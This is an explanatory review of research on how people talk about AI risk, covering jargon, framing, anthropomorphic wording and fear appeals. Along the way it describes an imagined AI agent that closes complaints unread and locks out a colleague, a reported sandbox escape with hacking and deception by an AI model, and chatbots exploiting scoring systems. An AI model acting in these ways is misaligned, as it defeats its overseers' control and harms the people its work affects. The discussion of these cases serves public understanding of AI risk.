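However, those experiments measured what the audience thought, while the complaint is about what happens when somebody repeats the plot. People who fear looking incompetent tend to keep quiet, and someone who compares AI to *The Terminator* at work may sound less level-headed than someone who mentions a faulty chatbot. The plot can also distract from the speaker's concern. A listener who pictures metal soldiers will ask where the robots would come from, when the speaker was worried about software that copies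 itself or deceives its owners.

On the other hand, a well-known film can be a convenient way to start a conversation. A software executive told the Wall Street Journal that his teenage children had wondered over dinner whether the "Matrix world" was imminent, a reference to the 1999 film in which machines keep people in a simulation. They could ask this without knowing anything about AI, and they probably didn't expect their father to laugh. The comparison may therefore work better for a teenager asking a question than for an adult giving a warning. A researcher could test the effect of a film reference by giving people the same short warning with and without one, then asking a month later whether they had passed it on.

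### One risk told in two ways

Suppose someone wants to explain to a friend why AI systems might become hard to control. They could say:

*An AI system with a target to meet may reach it in ways its owner never wanted, and may work around people who get in its way.*

Or they could tell a story about an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own:

*Imagine a woman who runs customer service for a furniture shop. She tells an AI agent to clear the backlog of complaints by Friday, and on Friday the backlog is gone. On Monday a father rings about a cot that broke. The agent had closed his complaint without reading it, along with 211 others. One of her colleagues had noticed on Thursday and tried to reopen them, so the agent had locked him out.*

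The first version contains no jargon, so the two differ mainly in form. A friend who hears the first version will probably ask "How do you know?" or "Has that ever happened?" These are good questions, but answering them takes evidence, and a speaker who doubts their own knowledge may regret raising the subject.

After the story, the friend can ask why the agent locked the colleague out, whether the baby was hurt, or why nobody switched the agent off. The friend might also say, "We've just started using one of those," which turns the conversation to something the friend knows better than the speaker does. The speaker needs no special knowledge for most of this. The question about the colleague is the most useful because it lets the speaker make the technical claim in answer to something the friend asked. The agent treated the colleague as an obstacle because reopening the complaints would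 have increased the backlog again.

The story has its own weaknesses. The friend may decide that the woman should have given clearer instructions, and that careful people have nothing to worry about. Because the story is set in a furniture shop, the speaker still has to explain why the same thing could happen in power stations and weapons laboratories, where far more is at stake. The friend will also want to know whether the story is true, and it isn't, which is why it begins with "imagine". A speaker who presented it as a real case would lose more trust than the story had gained. Where a real case exists, such as that of Robert Williams, it is safer to use that.

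An experiment comparing the two versions would have to record what listeners passed on, because they might easily mention the broken cot and leave out the colleague who was locked out.

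## Does plain language help?

The warning about the AI agent that cleared its complaints uses everyday words in both its one-sentence and story versions. A specialist might instead have said that misaligned agents pursue instrumental subgoals, and the friend would probably have nodded and changed the subject. Jargon, meaning specialist words that outsiders either do not know or understand differently, makes a message harder to understand and makes following it feel like work.

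Psychologists call how easy a message feels to take in its processing fluency. According to the theory, the effort of reading affects readers' opinion of the subject. After a tiring paragraph, they may decide that the subject is dull, doubtful or not for them.

### Feeling unqualified to join in

Hillary Shulman, a communication researcher at Ohio State University, and three colleagues tested this idea in *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement*. They had 650 US adults read three paragraphs, one each on self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of living tissue. About half read versions full of jargon, and the rest read the same information in ordinary words. In the jargon version, the surgical robot worked because of "AI integration through motion scaling and tremor reduction". The researchers counted "AI" as jargon too, so the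 plain version used "programming that makes the robot's movements more precise and less shaky" instead.

Ohio State University's *The use of jargon kills people's interest in science, politics* (2020) reports that people who read jargon were less interested in science, felt less informed about it and felt less qualified to discuss it. Shulman thinks hard words signal to readers "that they don't belong".

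The last of those results is the closest this research comes to everyday talk, but it is only a self-rating, given minutes after reading. The researchers did not ask whether people would mention surgical robots to anyone, or check later whether they had. The rating still matters because doubt about one's own competence is one of the better-supported reasons for staying silent.

Definitions did not help. Half of the jargon readers could hold the mouse over a hard term to see it explained in the words of the plain version, but they found the text just as difficult and felt just as put off as those without definitions. Some may not have bothered to look at the definitions, though. In conversation, the listener hears the explanation if a friend gives it right after using a hard word.

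In *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* (Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues, 2019), the same participants also rated the text for ease on a scale from 1 to 7. Jargon readers gave it an average of 4.57 and plain-language readers 5.27, a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations. People who found the text harder argued with it more, and people who argued more thought the technologies riskier. Through these two steps, jargon raised perceived risk by about a tenth of a point. The researchers measured most of this at one sitting, so they could not be sure that each step caused the next.

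Jargon made readers resist those paragraphs, which introduced new technologies. In a warning about AI, it may make them resist the warning, so the finding doesn't mean that campaigners can use jargon to make AI sound dangerous. In the first weeks of the pandemic, Shulman and Bullock (2020) had 393 US adults read about COVID-19, flooding or federal emergency policy for *Don't dumb it down*. Jargon made the text on emergency policy feel harder by 0.74 points out of 7 and the one on floods by 0.47, but it made no difference to the text on COVID-19. People who struggled found the message less credible. The researchers suggest that people put up with difficult words when they urgently want the information. For most people, loss of control over AI is probably more like a flood than a pandemic, since they accept that it could happen but don't expect it this week.

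One result complicates the usual advice to cut jargon. Among people who found the text equally easy, those who read the jargon version rated the message 0.35 points more credible than those who read the plain version. For floods, the difficulty added by jargon lowered the rating by only 0.16 points, so on balance jargon slightly raised credibility.

### Explanations that satisfy until someone asks

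Hard words can make a poor explanation seem better because readers assume the words mean something. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 participants. In several, people read circular explanations, which only restate what they are supposed to explain. Adding jargon made these more satisfying, even when the researchers had invented the words. Readers could see a gap in the plain version but assumed the jargon filled it. Jargon did not make complete explanations more satisfying, and readers found them harder to understand.

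In one experiment, 512 participants found jargon-filled explanations less satisfying after trying to write their own, and they also rated their own ability to explain the subject lower. Cruz and Lombrozo examined the better explanations by participants who had read a jargon-filled original and found that 78% contained no jargon. Other people judged these no better, on the whole, than explanations by participants who had never seen the jargon.

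Writing an explanation resembles answering a friend who asks "What does that mean?" Suppose a podcast guest says a chatbot threatened a user because it was "misaligned". The word sounds like a cause, but it means little more than that the chatbot did something its makers did not want. A listener may be satisfied with this explanation until a friend asks what it means.

### What people think "AI" is

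The word "AI" means different things to different people. In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked US adults which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer (29%), followed by robots and science fiction (8%), images and videos (7%), and generative AI or large language models (6%), the kind of software behind chatbots. Another 4% named the internet or technology in general, and 3% named search engines. The remaining answers were mostly too varied to be listed. A warning about "AI" may therefore make one person think of ChatGPT and another think of *The Terminator*.

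The confusion affects even basic questions, such as how often people use AI. In Pew's survey, 36% said they interacted with it several times a day or more. Two months later, YouGov (2026) asked 1,000 Americans how often they used AI tools, and only 18% said daily, even though the question mentioned recommendation systems and voice assistants. Someone scrolling through videos that software has chosen may feel they are interacting with AI but not using it.

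YouGov also asked what "LLM" stands for. Only 34% correctly chose "large language model", and 48% were not sure. Even among daily AI users, only 41% got it right. Correct answers fell with age, from 60% of Generation Z to 18% of baby boomers, so grandparents probably won't understand a student who uses the abbreviation at a family meal.

Quinnipiac University's March survey (2026) avoided some of this trouble by first describing AI as technology that enables computers to do tasks people typically do, such as creating text and images or making decisions. Even so, 53% of respondents said they knew just some or hardly anything about AI. The description would suit everyday conversation, although it is broad enough to include a pocket calculator.

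### Alignment, existential risk and superintelligence

Familiar words with a second, technical meaning mislead people more easily than jargon like "LLM", because people usually notice when they don't know a piece of jargon. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni argue in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) that the AI field is full of such words, and that companies and researchers benefit from them. A word such as "reasoning" impresses the public in its ordinary sense, and if anyone objects, experts can fall back on a narrow definition. The paper's term for this is "glosslighting", which it says can happen without any intention to deceive.

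The word "alignment" may make outsiders think of car wheels or, if they know it has to do with values, of moral harmony between AI and humanity. In practice, researchers usually work with something narrower, such as adjusting a system until it scores well on a measure of what people prefer. A parent who reads that a chatbot is "aligned" could take this to mean that it is safe. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) describes a similar mistake among specialists, who treat a system as safe if it does what its makers intend. A voice-cloning program that does exactly what a fraudster wants still harms the victim. "Getting AI to do what people mean" is a reasonable plain substitute, as long as the discussion also covers whose intentions count.

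"Existential risk" may remind people of an existential crisis, or of headlines calling a new tax an existential threat to pubs. Those who know that the term covers extinction may not know that it also covers outcomes people could survive. In plain words, the risk is that AI could kill everyone, or leave people with no say in what happens and no way to get it back.

The word "superintelligence" is confusing partly because people disagree about what intelligence is. LaCroix and colleagues cite a review that discusses more than 70 definitions. A listener who pictures a brilliant professor may reasonably object that professors rarely gain much power. Another may picture a conscious machine with ambitions and dismiss the idea as fantasy. The term refers to ability, including at planning, persuading and writing software, and such a system need not be conscious. "AI that beats people at nearly everything"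 is closer to this meaning and doesn't lead straight into an argument about minds.

Nobody seems to have asked a representative sample what these three terms mean to them, so it is unclear how common each misreading is. Pollsters could find out by asking people to explain the terms in their own words, as Pew did with "AI".

### Does it matter if people say that AI "thinks"?

Many critics want writers to avoid anthropomorphic language, which describes a machine as if it were a person. They worry that readers told a chatbot "thinks" or "decides" will overestimate it. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the wording has this effect. They recruited Americans online between January and May 2026 and randomly assigned each to one of five packets of articles. The 815 people who passed a reading test were divided as follows.

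| Subject of the packet | Wording | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Large language models | Human-like | 175 |
| Large language models | Not human-like | 162 |
| Recommendation systems, which suggest films or products | Human-like | 191 |
| Recommendation systems | Not human-like | 190 |
| Severe dangers of AI (the "Doomsday" packet) | As published | 97 |

According to one packet, nobody fully understood how the models "think and make the decisions they do"; its counterpart referred instead to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is to blame when AI does harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, whether safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society.

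The wording made almost no difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. With the two subjects combined, 12 of the 13 outcomes favoured the hypothesis of no difference and one was inconclusive. Lehr's formula suggests that the experiment, with about 360 readers in each group, could reliably detect a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations, so a large effect from one sitting is unlikely.

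The articles' content mattered more than their wording. After reading the Doomsday packet, participants were clearly more pessimistic about AI's effect on society (a Bayes factor of about 147,000) and had less faith in safety testing (37). But the evidence on whether their views about loss of control changed was inconclusive, even though the articles warned of catastrophe. The group was small, and the questions about control differed before and after reading. The study also had no group that read nothing, so this part of it is weaker than the comparison of wordings.

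None of the questions concerned conversation. In the closest task, participants described in their own words, before and after reading, a picture of someone chatting with a chatbot. Readers of the human-like packets did not clearly start using more human-like language than the others. Doomsday readers used more of it after reading than before. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this increase strong, but they report a Bayes factor of 2.7 and call a similar figure of 2.9 weak.

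A worried person can probably say that a chatbot "wants" something without misleading a friend much in a single conversation. LaCroix and colleagues could still be right, because they are concerned with years of headlines and advertising. Hou and colleagues also do not rule out that small effects build up.

### Does it help to explain why chatbots go wrong?

The plainest warning about AI in wide use is the line "AI can make mistakes" beneath many chatbots. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) compared this line with fuller warnings about using chatbots for health information. They registered their hypotheses in advance and randomly assigned 500 US adults to five groups. One group saw only the usual line. The other four read a series of cards, each describing a risk with an example conversation. These four groups differed in whether their cards covered general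 or health-specific risks, and in whether the cards explained which features of chatbots cause those risks.

Afterwards, everyone rated their trust in chatbots for health information on a scale from 1 to 5. People who saw only the usual line averaged 3.13 and people who read a card averaged 2.73, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Cards about health lowered trust by about a quarter of a standard deviation more than general cards did. The general cards also used medical examples, so it seems to help when the whole warning is about what the listener uses a chatbot for.

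The cards did not improve people's confidence about when to rely on a chatbot. It averaged 3.97 with the usual line and 3.85 with the cards, a difference that was not significant. In written comments, many participants said they would check important information, but few mentioned what they would check or how. Someone who passes on such a warning will therefore probably be asked when it is all right to use a chatbot, and may have no answer.

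Explaining the mechanism lowered trust by a further 0.21 standard deviations, just short of significance in the main test, and made no difference to confidence. With about 190 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of 0.3 or more, so explanations might still have a small benefit for trust. The researchers also kept the wording of the academic lists from which they took the risks, and they acknowledge that some of it may have been hard for people without a technical background. The explanations were written by specialists for other specialists, and plainer ones might do better.

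The effects also depended on what people already knew. Among people who saw only the usual line, those with the least understanding of AI trusted it most and felt surest about when to use it. The cards brought their trust closer to that of better-informed participants. Only the better-informed became more confident after reading the cards, while people who dislike thinking hard became less confident.

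Zhou and colleagues did not ask whether participants planned to discuss the warnings. However, one participant who was not personally worried, because they already knew the risks, did "have concern for others". Many people may need that kind of concern to bring the subject up with a parent who asks a chatbot about their heart pills.

### What simplicity costs

Simple language can also make people too sure of themselves. Scharrer et al. (2021) describe an "easiness effect", in which people who read an easy text about science find it more persuasive and overestimate their ability to judge its claims. Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy* reports an earlier study by the same group, in which readers considered what to advise a friend. They trusted their own judgement more, and felt less need to consult someone more knowledgeable, after reading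 articles written for the public than after reading articles written for experts. Researchers at the University of Cologne found that viewers understood simpler video summaries of studies better, but also considered them more credible and felt more able to evaluate the research themselves.

Plain language can make readers overconfident, but it did not when Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks (2025) gave 1,192 people a text with varying amounts of jargon, as reported in *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*. Readers of the plainer versions also thought the author was more honest and better intentioned. This matters for AI because the public doubts AI scientists' motives more than their competence.

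Some overconfidence may be useful in everyday talk, since people who wait until they understand AI thoroughly will never mention it. The drawback is that a better-informed colleague may later correct an overconfident speaker in front of others.

Plain speakers can also mislead by leaving out uncertainty. They might say "AI is going to get out of control" instead of "Some researchers think there is a small but real chance that AI could escape human control". The longer sentence also uses plain words, but people drop the uncertainty because the shorter one is easier to remember and more exciting to repeat.

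Metaphors mislead differently, by adding meanings the speaker never intended. LaCroix and colleagues object to "hallucination" because a chatbot that makes up a reference has not misperceived anything. It has produced likely text from its training data. The word also suggests an occasional illness, although the same process produces the right answers too. One article in the Doomsday packet compared the power of future AI with that of nuclear weapons. This conveys the scale of the danger, but somebody has to launch a nuclear weapon, while people who fear losing control of AI are afraid of systems that act without an order.

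When YouGov asked people to rank five animals by how "AI-like" they seemed, 25% put ants first, more than any other animal. An ant colony is a fair metaphor for many simple programs producing something that none of them planned, but it is a weak warning because few people worry about ants. The climate educators' blanket is a better metaphor because a blanket traps heat, roughly as carbon dioxide does.

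### One sentence in plain words

LaCroix and colleagues point out that technical work on alignment relies on narrow stand-ins for human values. A specialist might express the resulting risk like this:

*Because alignment methods optimise models against learned reward models, which are proxies for human preferences, capable systems may exploit errors in the proxy and produce outputs that score highly but are false.*

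A short version for a friend might be:

*Companies train chatbots by scoring their answers, so a chatbot may learn to say what gets a good score instead of what is true.*

The friend can understand this at once and repeat it the next day, but it leaves out several things. Without the word "alignment", the friend can't tell that the scoring is one of the main ways companies try to make chatbots behave well, and may suggest more of it as the cure. The learned reward model is also missing. People score only some of the answers, and a second program learns to copy their scoring and scores the rest, so it can make mistakes that no person would. Dropping the word "capable" matters because more capable systems may be better at finding those mistakes, so the problem could grow from a nuisance into a danger. The phrase "learn to say" also suggests that the chatbot knows the truth and prefers to lie,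 which the specialist never claimed.

A longer version recovers most of this without a single technical term:

*One of the main ways companies try to make chatbots behave is by scoring them. People score some of the answers, a second program learns to copy their scoring, and the company adjusts the chatbot until that program gives it high marks. But an answer can get high marks just because it sounds right, and the better chatbots get, the better they may be at sounding right.*

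This is about three times as long as the short version, and few people would sit through it unless they had asked for it. The writer of a leaflet has to choose between the two, but a speaker can start with the short version and give the longer one when the friend asks, "How do you mean?"

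## Are jobs and children easier to raise than extinction, and does alarm stop talk?

Someone who has found plain words for AI risk still has to choose which risk to talk about. Researchers call the choice of which side of a subject to emphasize "framing". A father may believe that AI could wipe out humanity and that it could take the office job his daughter is training for. He could open a conversation with either, and much of the advice to campaigners is to open with the job.

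Trippenbach and colleagues made a detailed case for this advice in November 2025. They wanted to know how to get people to sign petitions and press politicians for stronger rules, so conversation was at most a step toward that. They argue that warnings about extinction are unlikely to build a large movement, for three psychological reasons.

### Why extinction might be hard to take in

According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people anxious, and they defend themselves by playing down the reminder, rejecting it or holding more tightly to their beliefs. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* catches people's attention and then sets off this defence. They add that people are reluctant to talk about death even with loved ones, for example during cancer care.

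People also underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity keeps doubling. In an old story, a ruler agrees to put one grain on the first square of a chessboard and double the number on each square after that, without realising that the full board needs about 18 quintillion grains. Highly educated people make the same mistake, even when they know about it. Warnings that AI could soon escape human control often assume that AI will speed up its own improvement. A scenario such as *AI 2027* may therefore feel unrealistic to people who expect next year to be much like this one.

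Finally, people engage more readily with information they can connect to their own lives, which psychologists call the self-reference effect. Losing a child is easier for a parent to imagine than a machine takeover, which nobody has lived through. Trippenbach and colleagues note that Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, and even then they were rare. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, after news reports about the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, and searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time.

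*The Day After* frightened millions of people with a nuclear war that had never happened, which a sceptic could raise as an objection. But according to the paper, viewers in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War.

Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that no experiment has shown these three effects at work in conversations or messages about AI. The lack of a personal reference point also fits the evidence better than the other two explanations. If thoughts of death made people avoid a topic, they should have avoided the suicide of a teenager, yet they rushed to look it up. Difficulty grasping exponential growth should make sudden mass unemployment as hard to believe as sudden extinction. Search data are a poor guide to what people talk about, though, since someone who understands the phrase "AI extinction" has little reason to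 look it up. The claim that extinction cannot hold public attention also dates from before September 2026, when talk of it surged.

It may be possible to supply a missing reference point. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, 2025) describes a tournament of short exercises meant to make climate change feel relevant and action worthwhile. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *Many people believe climate change is happening but most don't act* (2025), the most effective way to motivate action was to guide people to imagine a future involving themselves and people close to them. The researchers also asked participants how likely they were to share climate headlines and petitions directly with people they knew, which is closer to everyday talk than most such studies get. Nobody has tried the exercises on AI risk.

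### Eighteen messages, four at a time

Trippenbach and colleagues then wanted to learn which messages about AI risk would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. On October 20 and 21, 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans using 18 short messages, three each on children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant saw 15 screens of four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling message on each screen.

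This method, called maximum difference scaling, avoids a common problem with ratings, where many people give every message a high mark. Having to pick one message out of four makes people show which matters more to them.

The scoring compares how often people pick a message as best and as worst. Each participant saw 60 messages in total, counting repeats, so each of the 18 appeared about 3,500 times across the whole sample. Suppose that people picked a message as most compelling 1,200 times and as least compelling 700 times. A simple score is the difference divided by the number of appearances:

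(1,200 − 700) / 3,500 ≈ 0.14

The scores only compare the messages with each other. A message that people pick as best and worst equally often scores zero. Every screen produces one best and one worst, so the pluses and minuses of all 18 messages cancel out, and some must score below zero even if participants found every message alarming.

Messages about jobs had the highest average score. Messages about children also did very well, and the three on that theme scored more consistently than those on any other. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, while participants more often picked those about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups, but people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six. People aged 65 and over responded most strongly to jobs and children,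 although few of them were likely to be worried about their own careers.

Three messages are a small sample for a theme. One of the three on mental health, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", did so badly that it pulled the theme's average down from about zero. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that a message's subject matters more than its style, and the steady results for jobs and children support this. But three different sentences about extinction might have done better or worse.

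The authors work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, which do campaigning or advocacy work. Seismic had already published a report on which everyday concerns might mobilise people, so the result suited a strategy it had begun to develop. But the authors also worry about extinction. They hope that rules introduced because of concerns about jobs and children, such as safety tests and independent audits, will later protect people from catastrophe too, and they would presumably have been glad to learn that the public wanted to hear about extinction directly.

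The test measured which of the 18 messages people preferred, but not whether they signed anything or mentioned a message to a friend. Even jobs, the top theme, has a weakness as a call to action. Participants in the researchers' focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Someone who thinks that way may also be embarrassed to tell friends that a program could replace them.

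### Do people raise what they rank highest?

Which risk ranks highest can depend on which risks are tested. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, describes a trial from March 2026 by Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements. The trial randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and scored how willing each harm made them to act. Environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The 18 American messages included nothing about the environment, so they could not show how it compared with jobs.

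The index gives the strongest theme exactly 100, so the scores have probably been rescaled to fill the range. A score of 14 therefore doesn't mean that 14% of readers were moved, and the underlying differences could be large or small. Still, this trial came closer to measuring behaviour than the American one. In its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab planned to record actions such as signing a petition as well as intentions, and more than a quarter of the participants went on to sign a real petition for AI regulation.

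Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the trial. Anger may help neighbours fighting a data centre together, since each can assume the others are angry too, but it is less obviously useful at a family meal. The climate activists and worried parents Wright and Irwin interviewed kept quiet to protect friendships and other people's moods, and opening a conversation angrily would have put both at risk.

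Ratings are much less lopsided when people consider each risk separately than when they have to choose between risks. Travis M.'s *What concerns people about AI?* reports a survey of 403 Americans, also from October 2025, in which participants rated 16 concerns one at a time from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). Misinformation, scams and the use of AI by authoritarian governments came top, and job losses came fourth. But every concern averaged above 2 ("somewhat concerned"), including superintelligence and handing more and more control to AI, except the possibility that AI systems themselves might suffer. People who rank extinction last in a forced choice may therefore still be quite concerned about it.

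None of these studies recorded what people had actually talked about. One British survey did, for jobs and children together, the two themes that did best in the American studies. *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds*, from King's College London, reports that most parents of 11- to 29-year-olds had not engaged with their children on AI. About three in ten had discussed what it might mean for their children's careers. In the same surveys, which the polling company Opinium ran in April 2026, 69% of workers said they were worried about the economic effects of AI job losses.

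Three in ten parents had talked to their child about AI and work, which should be the easiest of all these conversations to start. People do not automatically discuss a risk because it is close to home. Three in ten may still be high compared with the share who have discussed extinction with their children, which nobody seems to have measured.

### Starting with the present

A speaker can also begin with present harms and move on to larger ones. The research company Engagious tested this order on conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. It used dial tests, in which focus group members turn a dial to show how they feel about each passage as they hear it. Its report, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), recommends a script that starts with jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy, moves to a recent incident and then catastrophe,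 and ends with specific laws.

In the July round, the script asked listeners to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the August round, details emerged of an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its "sandbox" (a closed testing environment), hacked others and acted deceptively. The new script told this story instead of quoting the executives, and this led listeners to stop treating catastrophe as conjecture. Most had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

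Focus groups are small, and Engagious had no control group, measured reactions to a script, and changed other things between rounds, such as admitting that the risk sounds like Hollywood. But the result supports one part of the argument about reference points. Executives' predictions gave conservatives nothing to picture, but they could picture an escape that had already happened. Hearing about the escape also gave people in the room something to talk about, and they started bringing up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*.

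### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some people object to hearing about extinction because they think it takes attention away from the damage AI is already doing, an idea researchers call the distraction hypothesis. In 2023, *Nature* published an editorial with the headline "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. A colleague who has seen biased software reject good job applicants may hear talk of extinction as a way of changing the subject.

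Hoes and Gilardi tested it in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 participants recruited through Prolific. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Each experiment randomly divided participants into four groups. Three groups read five headlines each, with a few lines of text under every headline. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

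Participants then judged whether AI was capable of causing each type of outcome, how likely that outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these judgements compared with the control group.

| Judgement | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
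| AI can cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Present harms are likely (1 to 10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Present harms would matter (1 to 10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

*Not significant after adjustment for the number of comparisons.*

The adjustment is needed because the researchers registered 69 hypotheses. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four of them would be significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

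The fall of 0.42 in May is the only result that looks like distraction, and its adjusted p-value of 0.051 narrowly missed the threshold for significance. A month later, with more participants, the same question produced a small rise that could easily be chance. If the four groups in June were equal in size, each had 1,200 people. By Lehr's formula, that is enough to detect a difference of about 0.12 standard deviations, so a large distraction effect would have shown up.

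These results are evidence against the idea that people simply shut out messages about extinction. Participants who read the headlines became more willing to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. If they had been defending themselves against thoughts of death, their belief should have stayed the same or weakened. In another respect, Hoes and Gilardi agree with Trippenbach and colleagues. Participants in every group thought that present harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them. They rated the two kinds of harm about equally on how much they would matter.

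The experiments could not show whether one subject displaces another in conversation, because participants rated each harm separately and could raise one rating without lowering another. In conversation, time is limited, and a group that spends its lunch break on superintelligence has less time to discuss facial recognition. Critics often worry more about institutions than about conversation. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the experiments leave open whether talk of extinction affects funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers politics as well as public opinion and judges the distraction claim largely unsupported, since attention to present harms has held steady or grown alongside talk of extinction. However, that attention might have grown faster without talk of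 extinction, and the trend alone cannot rule this out.

Mentioning extinction probably won't make a friend care less about deepfakes. It may still annoy a friend who believes such talk distracts from present harms, and that friend will need to hear that the speaker cares about deepfakes too.

### Why alarm may need something to do

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade by describing a threat, like the pictures of damaged lungs in antismoking campaigns. Researchers have disagreed about fear appeals for decades. *Appeal to fear in health care* cites Janis and Feshbach, who in 1953 described three ways people resist an alarming message. They stop paying attention, they turn against the person delivering it, or they avoid the subject by forgetting it, losing interest or playing it down. For example, a friend who hears about extinction might check the football scores, call the speaker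 hysterical or remark that people said the same about the millennium bug.

The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model in 1992 to explain why some fear appeals work and others provoke this resistance. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* sets out its steps. People who feel threatened consider whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether they can carry it out (self-efficacy). If they believe both, they try to control the danger, for example by looking for information or booking a vaccination. If they don't, they try to control their fear instead, by avoiding, rejecting or minimising the message. Under this model, making a threat more frightening without offering a remedy can make people less willing to listen.

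The evidence broadly supports fear appeals, but it is messy. *Going with the Grain of Cognition* reports that the most comprehensive meta-analysis, by Tannenbaum and colleagues in 2015, concluded that they work, while adding that they may backfire when people feel unable to follow the advice. *Misinformation lingers in memory* notes that they seem more successful in encouraging a single act, such as getting a vaccination, than repeated behaviour. It also describes a case in which pictures of sick children, meant to show parents why vaccines matter, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

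*Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles, most of them from 2020 or later, and finds that fear appeals generally had good effects on information seeking, word of mouth, attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured behaviour, and in it people who saw a flipchart with a frightening message about tetanus were no more likely to get vaccinated than people who saw one without it. Alarm may be better at getting people to look up information or pass it on than at getting them to act, which would help everyday conversation.

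AI doesn't fit the model well, because one person can do little about a loss of control. Engagious found that conservatives suspicious of "more regulation" accepted specific measures, such as requiring companies to have a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. A concrete proposal like this at least gives listeners something to support or oppose.

A warning could also recommend talking about the risk, which nearly anyone can do. But the next listener will be frightened too, and will need something to do besides passing the warning on.

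FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises communicators to move away from stories of inevitable harm and explain how people can design AI openly and for the public good. This fits Witte's model, since nobody can act against something inevitable. The advice draws on interviews, group discussions and survey experiments that involved 8,255 Americans between December 2022 and August 2024. But the research dealt with social effects such as bias and aimed at public understanding. A speaker who thinks extinction is likely unless governments act can say it is avoidable without pretending it is improbable.

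### The same risk in three tones

Only one experiment seems to have varied the tone of a warning about AI and then asked about conversation. Johanna Roniger ran it for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or to a control group. Every article said that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if people misused them or lost control of them. The fear version focused on the risks, the hope version gave more space to promising ways of reducing them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope. Readers then reported which emotions they felt and answered questions about AI.

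The fear article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), 9% of people who read the fear article rated the risk at 7, compared with 2% of the control group. Among those readers, the share who rated it 1 was a third of the control group's. The article's tone made readers more afraid but also somewhat more doubtful, so it raised perceived risk less than it would have if they had found it as credible as the other articles.

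The articles' effects varied by policy. All three increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. The hopeful article did slightly better than the others, but the differences among the three could have been due to chance. Roniger attributes the hopeful article's success to credibility and to readers' belief that regulation would work (response efficacy). The fear article was the most effective at increasing support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

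Finally, participants said how likely they were to look for more information about the risks, and to start a conversation about them, in the next six months. Readers of the fear article and readers of the hopeful article both had significantly stronger intentions than the control group, though the effects were small. On this evidence, neither alarm nor reassurance stops people from meaning to talk. Any strong emotion seemed to help, so an article that stirs little emotion may be the worst choice.

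The evidence that emotion helped is weaker than the evidence that the articles did. Roniger randomly assigned the articles but not the emotions, and people who already care about technology may both feel more when they read about it and be more inclined to discuss it. She acknowledges that she used only one article for each tone, so some other feature of the text may explain its effect. She also says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and asks readers to treat the results with caution. If the control group read nothing about AI, a dull article about it might have prompted them to think of talking just as well.

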